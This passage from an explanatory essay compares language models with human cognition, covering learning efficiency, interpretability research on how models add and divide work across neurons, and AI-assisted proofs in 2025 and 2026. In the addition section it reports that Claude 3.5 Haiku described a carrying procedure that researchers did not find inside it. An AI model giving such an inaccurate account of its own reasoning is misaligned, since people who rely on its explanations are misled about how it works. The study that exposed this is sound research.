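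Other mistakes come from training on text. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A year later the team tested o1, an early reasoning model. It did far better overall, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely.

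Some differences between models and people come from how researchers test them. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", for example, "holds" has to agree with "man". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which several models did worse than chance on sentences like this. People generally do better, but the people tested had received instructions and the models had not. When Lampinen gave a newer model two example sentences first, the model outperformed people on almost all such structures.

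The likely reason is that a transformer can use every earlier word directly, while a person has to hold the sentence in a limited memory. This is also why Centaur can recall 256 digits. People cope with their limits partly by ignoring things. In a 2026 experiment that Lappin describes, Jang and colleagues showed people and models a picture before asking how natural a sentence sounded. The picture moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale but had little effect on people's.

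Lappin also reports a comparison of stories that people and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, wrote about the same sequences of film images. On a combined measure of coherence, people scored 0.50 and the models between 0.32 and 0.45. The human stories were also harder to predict. For one of the three models used to measure this, each token of a human story was about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely options, compared with three or four for the models' stories. The human stories were harder for the other two to predict as well, though models' writing may be unusually easy for other models to predict.

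### Similar concepts, different individuals

A model can become more useful without becoming less human-like. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models which of two things was more like a third, using 128 everyday concepts such as "lion" and "banjo". They used each model's 35,000 answers to build a map with similar concepts close together, and compared it with a map based on human judgements. Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than those trained only to predict text. The number of weights made little difference.

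Matching people in general is easier than matching a particular person. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, collected papers by 217 AI researchers and asked models to approach a new topic as a given researcher would. Another model rated the results from 1 to 5. These are Llama 3.1's scores for making similar strategic choices:

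| What the model had read | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the researcher | 3.15 |
| Another researcher's work | 2.95 |
| The researcher's work on earlier topics | 3.23 |
| The researcher's work on the same topic | 3.77 |

Giving the model a researcher's earlier work hardly helped unless that work was about the same topic. This suggests that the model mostly picked up what the researcher had said about a subject, and little of how they approach problems in general. But published papers are a polished record of how researchers think, and the model that gave the ratings may have missed subtler similarities.

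### How much language a learner needs

Language models learn from far more words than children do. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words as even a child in a talkative family hears by that age.

But a model needs much of this text to learn facts and skills that no 12-year-old has. In the BabyLM challenge of 2023, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words. The best entry scored higher overall on the organisers' language tests than a model trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, though entrants could train on the same text many times.

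Children also get information that a text model does not, since they see what people are talking about and can ask questions. Evolution may also have prepared them to learn language. Some linguists think this preparation consists of innate rules specific to language, and that a learner without them could learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. An impossible language might, for example, make a sentence negative by adding a word after the third word, whatever that word is.

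*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes a study in which language models learned English more easily than every impossible version of English tested. The models had no innate grammar, but their design favours patterns that link nearby words, which real languages tend to have. People may also be able to learn impossible languages. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases needed to learn language can be looser and more general than many linguists had assumed.

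People still need fewer examples in some other areas. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a test in which people learned to recognise new objects from fewer than ten examples, and did so faster than the strongest image-recognition networks tested. However, an adult in such a test has years of visual experience, so it is fairer to compare the adult with a trained network that is given something new, as Lake and Baroni did, than with a network that starts from random weights.

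### Local changes and backpropagation

Backpropagation adjusts each weight according to its effect on the final error, but a synapse seems to have much less information available. In a common simplified model, its strength changes by:

Δw = η × x × y × m

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η sets the speed of learning. m is a chemical signal, such as dopamine, that reaches many synapses at once. It can indicate that things went better than expected, but not how each synapse contributed to an error.

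The brain may have ways to approximate backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if it sends errors back through fixed random connections, so the return connections don't have to match the forward ones. But this method worked poorly on large image-recognition tasks.

Another possibility is that the brain learns by a different principle from backpropagation. Yuhang Song and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. If an ear injury kept the bear from hearing the water, backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less of a salmon smell. Song and colleagues propose that neurons first settle into the activity that fits the new situation, and that synapses then change to preserve it. In their simulations, this interfered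 less with what a network had already learned than backpropagation did. It is still uncertain whether brains do this.

### Learning after training

A person's synapses keep changing throughout life, whereas developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it. Orr's group makes this point about Centaur, which can take in new information only as additional text. A model can learn a great deal from such text. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, learned a new language from examples with its weights fixed. But because the weights don't change, the model needs the examples again next time.

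Developers could keep training a model while it is in use, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Brains seem to reduce this problem by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them, partly during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly. Developers similarly mix old examples with new ones when they update a model.

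A network can also lose its ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one case accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, although the tasks did not get harder. The researchers prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used units.

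By late 2026 models had become much better at learning within a single session. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests how efficiently a player learns, rose from under 1% in March to at least 70% in November. An assistant can carry some of what it learns into later sessions by saving notes and rereading them. This works well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

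## How language models compute inside, and how brains divide the work, 2025 to 2026

One way to tell apart two systems that always give the same answers, such as the carrying box and the counting box, is to remove a part and see what goes wrong. The carrying box has a part that stores carried digits, and the counting box doesn't. Without that part, the carrying box would get 38 + 47 wrong but still get 31 + 42 right.

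Researchers can intervene in a language model very precisely, because they can read the activity of every unit, change one and run the same text again. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that such evidence is hard to get from people. Neuroscientists depend on patients with brain damage and on magnetic stimulation, which is coarse. They can control neurons more finely with light, but only in animals.

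Even in a model, removing a part can mislead researchers. A unit's activity is seldom exactly zero, so setting it to zero may make the model fail simply because the value is abnormal. Activation patching avoids this problem by giving the unit the value it had on a different example. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should predict "are". If giving a unit its value from "The key on the cabinet" makes the model predict "is" instead, that unit helps track whether the subject is plural.

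### How a Claude model added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds two-digit numbers. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using up to 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than single units. Then they mapped which features influenced which others as the model completed "36+59=".

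The calculation splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The last-digit path works like a memorised table, and a network needs some step of this kind because a single unit cannot detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. The unit's total input for 1 + 4 plus its total input for 2 + 3 equals its total input for 1 + 3 plus its total input for 2 + 4, because the same four numbers are involved. If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. An extra layer that first recognises particular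 combinations of numbers solves the problem, as it does for "exclusive or".

The researchers tested their account by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which was still about the right size but ended in the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, though by the same logic it should have answered 92. Their account is probably incomplete, since the second network reproduced the model's activity with an error of about 22%.

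The model also uses the table when the text contains no written sum. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal, the feature for 6 + 9 helped it predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers substituted the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the feature works in different contexts and is not a stored answer to one question.

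When asked how it got 95, the model answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no such procedure inside the model. They suggest it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through a separate process.

The model's method differs only partly from a person's. Many people also know the one-digit sums by heart, and most can estimate. But people don't normally combine a rough estimate with a last digit to get an exact sum. Someone using the schoolbook method can't finish the tens before the ones, because the tens may need a carried digit.

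People also misreport how they reach decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. None of them mentioned its position as a reason. Still, a person who has just carried a 1 on paper can usually say so. The model had been told to answer in one word, so it had no written steps to look back on. A model that writes out each digit may use the schoolbook method.

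Other researchers describe addition in language models differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple condition, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. Together these neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring gives its size, and its position around the coil works like a clock hand. On a dial with ten marks, moving nine places on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

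These accounts may describe the same calculation, since a dial with ten marks is another way to find a last digit. None of them matches the carrying box or the counting box. In Marr's terms, the models do the same task as a person adding in columns but use a different algorithm.

### Forty-six tasks and four brain networks

A model could add differently from people and still divide its work as a brain does. Neuroscientists have found that language, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects each engage a different network of brain regions. Mathematics, logic and computer code engage a fourth, the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task. Some researchers dispute parts of this account. Elliot Murphy, for example, has argued that the evidence for a separate language network depends too much on fMRI.

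Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the same four-way division in six language models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights. Their 46 tasks consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers:

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" needs "stand", but "The actress" needs "stands" |
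| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 is 3, but 130 − 129 is 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck floats, but an iron chain sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali feels joyful after winning, but sad after losing |

They kept only the pairs for which a model got both answers right. To find the neurons behind those answers, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Here a "neuron" is a unit in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. The method has these steps:

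1. Run both versions of a problem through the model and record each neuron's activity.
2. Use a backward pass, as in training, to calculate how much a small change in each neuron would shift the model's preference between the two answers. This is the neuron's gradient.
3. Multiply the two:

   score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

4. Add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and keep the top 0.1% of neurons.

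Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 after "The keys" and 1 after "The key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects the plural just as well but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so its score is also zero. The smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons, so patching them one at a time would take 1.3 million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once by assuming that a neuron's effect grows in proportion to the change in its activity.

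Han and colleagues then measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random lists would share only about two, so the domains are far from completely separate.

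A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most of the neurons for all four domains were in the same middle and late layers, and only language neurons were common in the early layers. So the models' specialised neurons are mixed together, unlike the brain's networks, which occupy different regions.

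### What broke when the neurons were disabled

Since attribution patching only estimates a neuron's effect, Han and colleagues also tested the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task and gave them the values from the wrong version of the problem while the model did a different task. These are the average losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons disabled | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
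|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The overall figure of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 comparisons within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

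The losses are also large partly because the replacement values push the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, the researchers instead set the neurons to zero, which is closer to what a stroke does. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the loss within social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.5. Disabling neurons still did more damage within a domain than outside it, but the model evidently still performed fairly well without them.

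The division is clearest among the neurons with the highest scores. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Han and colleagues explain that longer lists include less specialised neurons and overlap more by chance. But two random lists of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, while lists from different domains overlapped by 10.2%. The models seem to have small groups of specialised neurons, along with many neurons that different kinds of task share.

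### GPT-2 and the wording of the tasks

The tasks themselves might have produced the division in any model. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It got 77% of the language pairs right, but only 3% of the formal pairs, 5% of the physical ones and 9% of the social ones. Random guessing would get 25%. GPT-2 did worse than that on those last three because it usually chose the same answer for both versions, which guarantees one mistake.

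GPT-2's neurons separated language from reasoning but hardly distinguished the three kinds of reasoning. So the tasks alone don't produce the four-way division in every model. But if a model barely responds to the difference between two versions of a problem, attribution patching can detect little. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions. Testing saved copies of one large model from different stages of training would show more clearly whether the division appears along with the ability to reason.

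Tasks in the same domain also use similar words and formats. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for instance, share a prompt with two worked examples. Han and colleagues therefore tried grouping the tasks by the similarity of their text. The best of four methods, which compared the meanings of whole sentences, reached an agreement of 0.39 with the four domains, half the figure for grouping by neurons. Similar meaning explains some of the neuron overlap, but apparently not all of it. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for similar meaning, though the effect was about a third as large as when they accounted for text similarity with the other three methods.

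### Mixed results from other studies

Earlier searches for brain-like divisions had mixed results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) found language units in 18 models by comparing the units' responses to sentences and made-up words. Disabling these units impaired language more than disabling the same number of other units did. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where they did the work, the researchers compare the effect to a stroke that severely damages language but spares other abilities. The same approach gave unclear results for reasoning.

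Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for units specialised for theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe. To find them, they compared stories about a person with an outdated belief with stories about an outdated photograph, which involve no mind. Across 11 language models, disabling the most active 1% of units did no more harm than disabling random ones. Disabling units chosen with arithmetic problems harmed theory of mind more than disabling those chosen with the stories.

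How Jamaa and colleagues chose units may explain the conflict with the later study. They used only ten stories of each kind and picked units by their activity, but a unit can be very active without affecting the answer. Attribution patching uses the gradient to exclude such units.

Hanna and colleagues searched five models for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can do a task by themselves. Five of their tasks tested the rules of language, and five tested its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits for the two groups overlapped little, as one would expect if models were organised like brains. But circuits for different rule tasks also overlapped little with one another, whereas the brain seems to use one network for all of them. Circuits for rule tasks worked better on other rule tasks than on tasks that tested use, so they may have had something in common that the overlap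 didn't measure.

Han and colleagues may have found more overlap in language because their tasks were more alike. Six of the eight came from one collection of grammar tests, and four of those tested whether words agree in number. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that models use the same units for different kinds of agreement, so these tasks probably overlap more than grammar and word meaning do.

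*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found that theory of mind and pragmatics (understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words) use some of the same units in 20 models. This may be another resemblance to people, since the brain's theory-of-mind network also helps them understand sarcasm.

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made a more direct comparison than Han and colleagues, who did not record any brains. They used prompts or extra training to turn models into "experts" in six domains, such as numbers or social life. Then they tested whether each expert had the highest brain score of the six in the regions associated with its domain. Matching experts ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the result was statistically significant in 12. Making the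 model an expert on something irrelevant, such as zebra stripes, had no comparable effect.

This suggests that language models represent some of the same content as brain regions outside the language network. But a model told to concentrate on social life will represent more about people, which will make activity in regions that respond to people easier to predict. That could happen whether or not the model uses separate neurons for social reasoning.

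In *A Unified Geometric Space Bridging AI Models and the Human Brain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the attention patterns of 151 models with seven brain networks. They treated both as graphs and reduced each graph to five numbers, such as the average number of steps between two points. Language models mostly fell into the most brain-like group. But models that performed better were not always more brain-like. The vision model DINOv2 was in the least brain-like group, while its predecessor DINO was in the most brain-like one. Five numbers are also a very coarse description, since two graphs could match on all five without sharing a single connection.

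### A general principle of intelligence, or a human inheritance

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity, or functional specialisation, may be a general principle of intelligent systems. They compare it to wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds because both had to fly. One explanation for the brain's specialisation is that it saves energy by keeping most neurons inactive. Language models specialise even though their training doesn't penalise active neurons, so specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. Saving energy may still be part of why brains specialise.

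Their own explanation is that separate neurons keep simultaneous calculations from interfering with one another. To predict the end of a detective novel, for example, a model may need to work out motives, alibis and the path of a bullet together. Separation would also reduce catastrophic forgetting.

However, language models learned from text that people wrote, whereas bats evolved flight independently of birds. People sort their writing by subject, so an algebra textbook seldom discusses jealousy. A model could pick up its division of work from this sorting, even if other intelligent systems would divide their work differently.

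Han and colleagues do cite networks that became specialised without human text. One that learned to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate part for each. These cases support the general claim that learning varied tasks encourages specialisation, but they don't show that a system with no human teachers would develop the four domains found in people.

The choice of tasks raises a similar problem, because the researchers picked tasks to represent four domains and then set the grouping program to find four groups. A study of tasks about cooking, law, sport and music might also find four groups, but nobody would infer that the brain has a cooking network. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner.

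Their best reply is the result for computer code. Code has a vocabulary and a grammar, as language does, but in the models it shared neurons with mathematics, and in people it relies mainly on the multiple demand network. Code could have shared neurons with language instead, though some of the code tasks involved arithmetic and were likely to overlap with mathematics anyway. Han and colleagues propose using models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then scanning people to test the predictions. A series of correct predictions about tasks that nobody had yet assigned to a network would be much stronger evidence than the present grouping.

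## Mathematical results no person had reached, 2025 to 2026

An open problem in mathematics is a good test of whether a model can do what no person has done. Nobody has published the answer, so the model can't have copied it from its training text. If the problem is famous, many of the best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve it, so the human baseline is very high. A computer can also check the proof, usually with Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs so precisely that a small core program, the kernel, can test every step against fixed rules. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that other programs can check the same proof independently.

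The test can still go wrong if a problem only seems to be open. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted what seemed to be the first solution by a language model alone to a problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The test can also go wrong if the formal statement differs from the question mathematicians meant to ask, because Lean will then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

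### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal, but the problems had known answers and a few students solved all six. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes what came next. In October Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles used ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether a common optimisation method always settles on the lowest point. ChatGPT kept producing false proofs, but Ryu fed the useful, correct steps back to it and had a full proof within about a week. In February 2026 mathematicians set ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any training data, and models solved more than half of them with varying amounts of help.

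Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had meanwhile found an Erdős problem that really was open, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved it in January. Price later got a solution to a harder one, number 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, also of UCLA, as saying that everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas. Tao also said that the raw proof was poor and needed an expert to make sense of it.

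### Two false conjectures

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as the number of pairs does in a suitably scaled square grid. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

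The model's construction used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a simpler version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. Other people substantially improved the result within weeks, and four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. So people could understand and build on the model's idea, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

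The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to calculate a new point from the coordinates of an old one. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). It is reversible, because the input can be recovered from the output (u, v) as x = u and y = v − u². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map is reversible if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

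In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the company's model Fable. It is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why the example works. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, describes this as getting the "how" without the "why". Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Something must therefore have guided the model to it, though not necessarily what would have guided a person.

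### More zeros on the line

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers for which the sum has no value. The places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single vertical line. If it is true, the number of primes below any large number is always close to a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

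By the summer of 2026 people had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros are on the line. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going".

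The proof combines several lines of human work, including a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000 and recent papers that extended a technique from 1973. One of its main steps is an inequality that uses a total and a sum of squares. In a simple inequality of this type, if a list of numbers has a positive total T and their squares add up to S, at least T²/S of the numbers must be positive. For example, a list with a total of 6 and squares that add up to 12 must contain at least three positive numbers. In Claude's proof, zeros on the line correspond to the positive part of a more complicated object and zeros off the line to the negative part.

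Anthropic did not expect these techniques to prove the full hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

### How fluids reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI announced that this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

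Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents running on an internal model worked for 88 hours and exchanged nearly five million messages. Another model then wrote the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, while computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) puts it at no less than about $15 million.

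The overall strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to build a flow in layers by adding ever finer ripples to an existing solution. In a post that day about related work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, Tao (2026) explained that the larger movements amplify each new set of ripples until it dominates the flow, just in time for the next set. Their method could make the speed infinite, but the combined layers needed an outside force that wasn't smooth. The AI systems found ways to keep that force smooth.

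Alpöge and Buckmaster had used several AI models to solve the corresponding problem for fluids without friction, and announced their solution 12 hours before OpenAI announced its result. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method after hearing of their progress. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs. But OpenAI acknowledged that rumours of their success had inspired its attempt, so people at least influenced the choice of problem.

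In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved that the speed can become infinite even without an outside force. They used a different strategy, which experts had expected to work. They started from a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and proved that an exact solution exists nearby.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

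On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035.

The proof derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the hypothesis. The method relies on multiplicity, or how many times over a polynomial is zero at a point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, but if it is zero ten times over at each of them, it has at most ten. Finding a polynomial with high multiplicity at every point of interest therefore limits the number of such points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity.

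Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding full problem. Claude then proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", which convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X lifts, or a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge wrote that Claude made dozens of contributions as striking as this one and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks and started from a related result by OpenAI's AI, which OpenAI had announced on 6 October.

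The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge also had a draft in ordinary mathematical prose but did not publish it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he first gave the draft's length as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it had about 60,000.

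Nobody had to understand the code to verify it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof on these grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
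4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Maier points out that no one, including Alpöge, can explain the proof from end to end. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks it as less "digested" than that day's two results on fluids.

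### Invariant subspaces in five pages

The proof that Anthropic released on 2 December was far shorter. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind must leave some part of a space in place. When a ball rotates, for example, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The operation has to be linear and can't stretch things without limit, and the part left in place can't be just the zero point or the whole space.

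An internal Claude model showed that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operation on a Hilbert space that leaves no smaller part of the space in place. Mathematicians had already built such operations in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. Hilbert spaces always have angles, and that extra structure had left open the possibility that no such operation existed there. The paper is five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean version, and three separate checkers accepted it.

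The two proofs are evidence of different abilities. A person could hardly have written 17 million lines of code, so the Riemann proof may have depended heavily on endurance. Any expert could have written down the five-page proof once they had the idea, so endurance in writing can't explain it. But finding that idea may have taken a very long search with many failed attempts.

### How often the models fail

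Companies announce solutions more readily than failures, so the famous results say little about how often the models succeed. Some projects did report how many problems they tried:

| System | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, 2025 | 67 | Beat the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36 |
| A later DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems | Solved 9, or 2.5% |
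| An unreleased OpenAI model, October 2026 | About 4,000 | Solved or made progress on 372, or about 9% |

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the figure of 4,000 and adds that the model usually received only one prompt. The rates aren't comparable, because the problems differed in difficulty and some of AlphaEvolve's already had good answers. There is also no human baseline, because nobody gave the same 4,000 problems to a group of mathematicians. As a rough guide, Noga Alon of Princeton, a leading expert in the field, estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems in his career.

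OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October papers the day after release because of a sign error. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticises the rest for failing to credit earlier ideas and for splitting 372 results across 719 documents. A 9% success rate is less of a problem in mathematics than in engineering or surgery, because a checker can discard the failures and one valid proof is enough.

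### Reasoning, memory and search

Piffer (2026) argues in *AI Isn't Outthinking Mathematicians. It's Out-Remembering Them* that the models' main advantage is memory. Human working memory is very limited, and children with more of it tend to do better at mathematics than other children with similar IQs. A model's context, the text it can use at one time, can hold hundreds of equations, conditions and abandoned attempts. Piffer compares the context to a gigantic notebook but concedes that models sometimes overlook what is in it.

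Speed and the use of many copies also played a large part. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, as much as 440 people do in a year at 2,000 hours each. Claude produced 31 million tokens in the search that raised the bound on zeta zeros. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person talking at 200 words a minute would need more than 1,900 hours to say as much.

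But memory and speed don't explain why some attempts succeeded. There are so many possible arguments that even 10,000 agents would fail if they chose their steps at random. The Jacobian counterexample and the theta-lift idea both required good judgement about where to look. The most likely explanation is that training on checkable answers improved the models' judgement, and parallel search gave them many more chances to use it.

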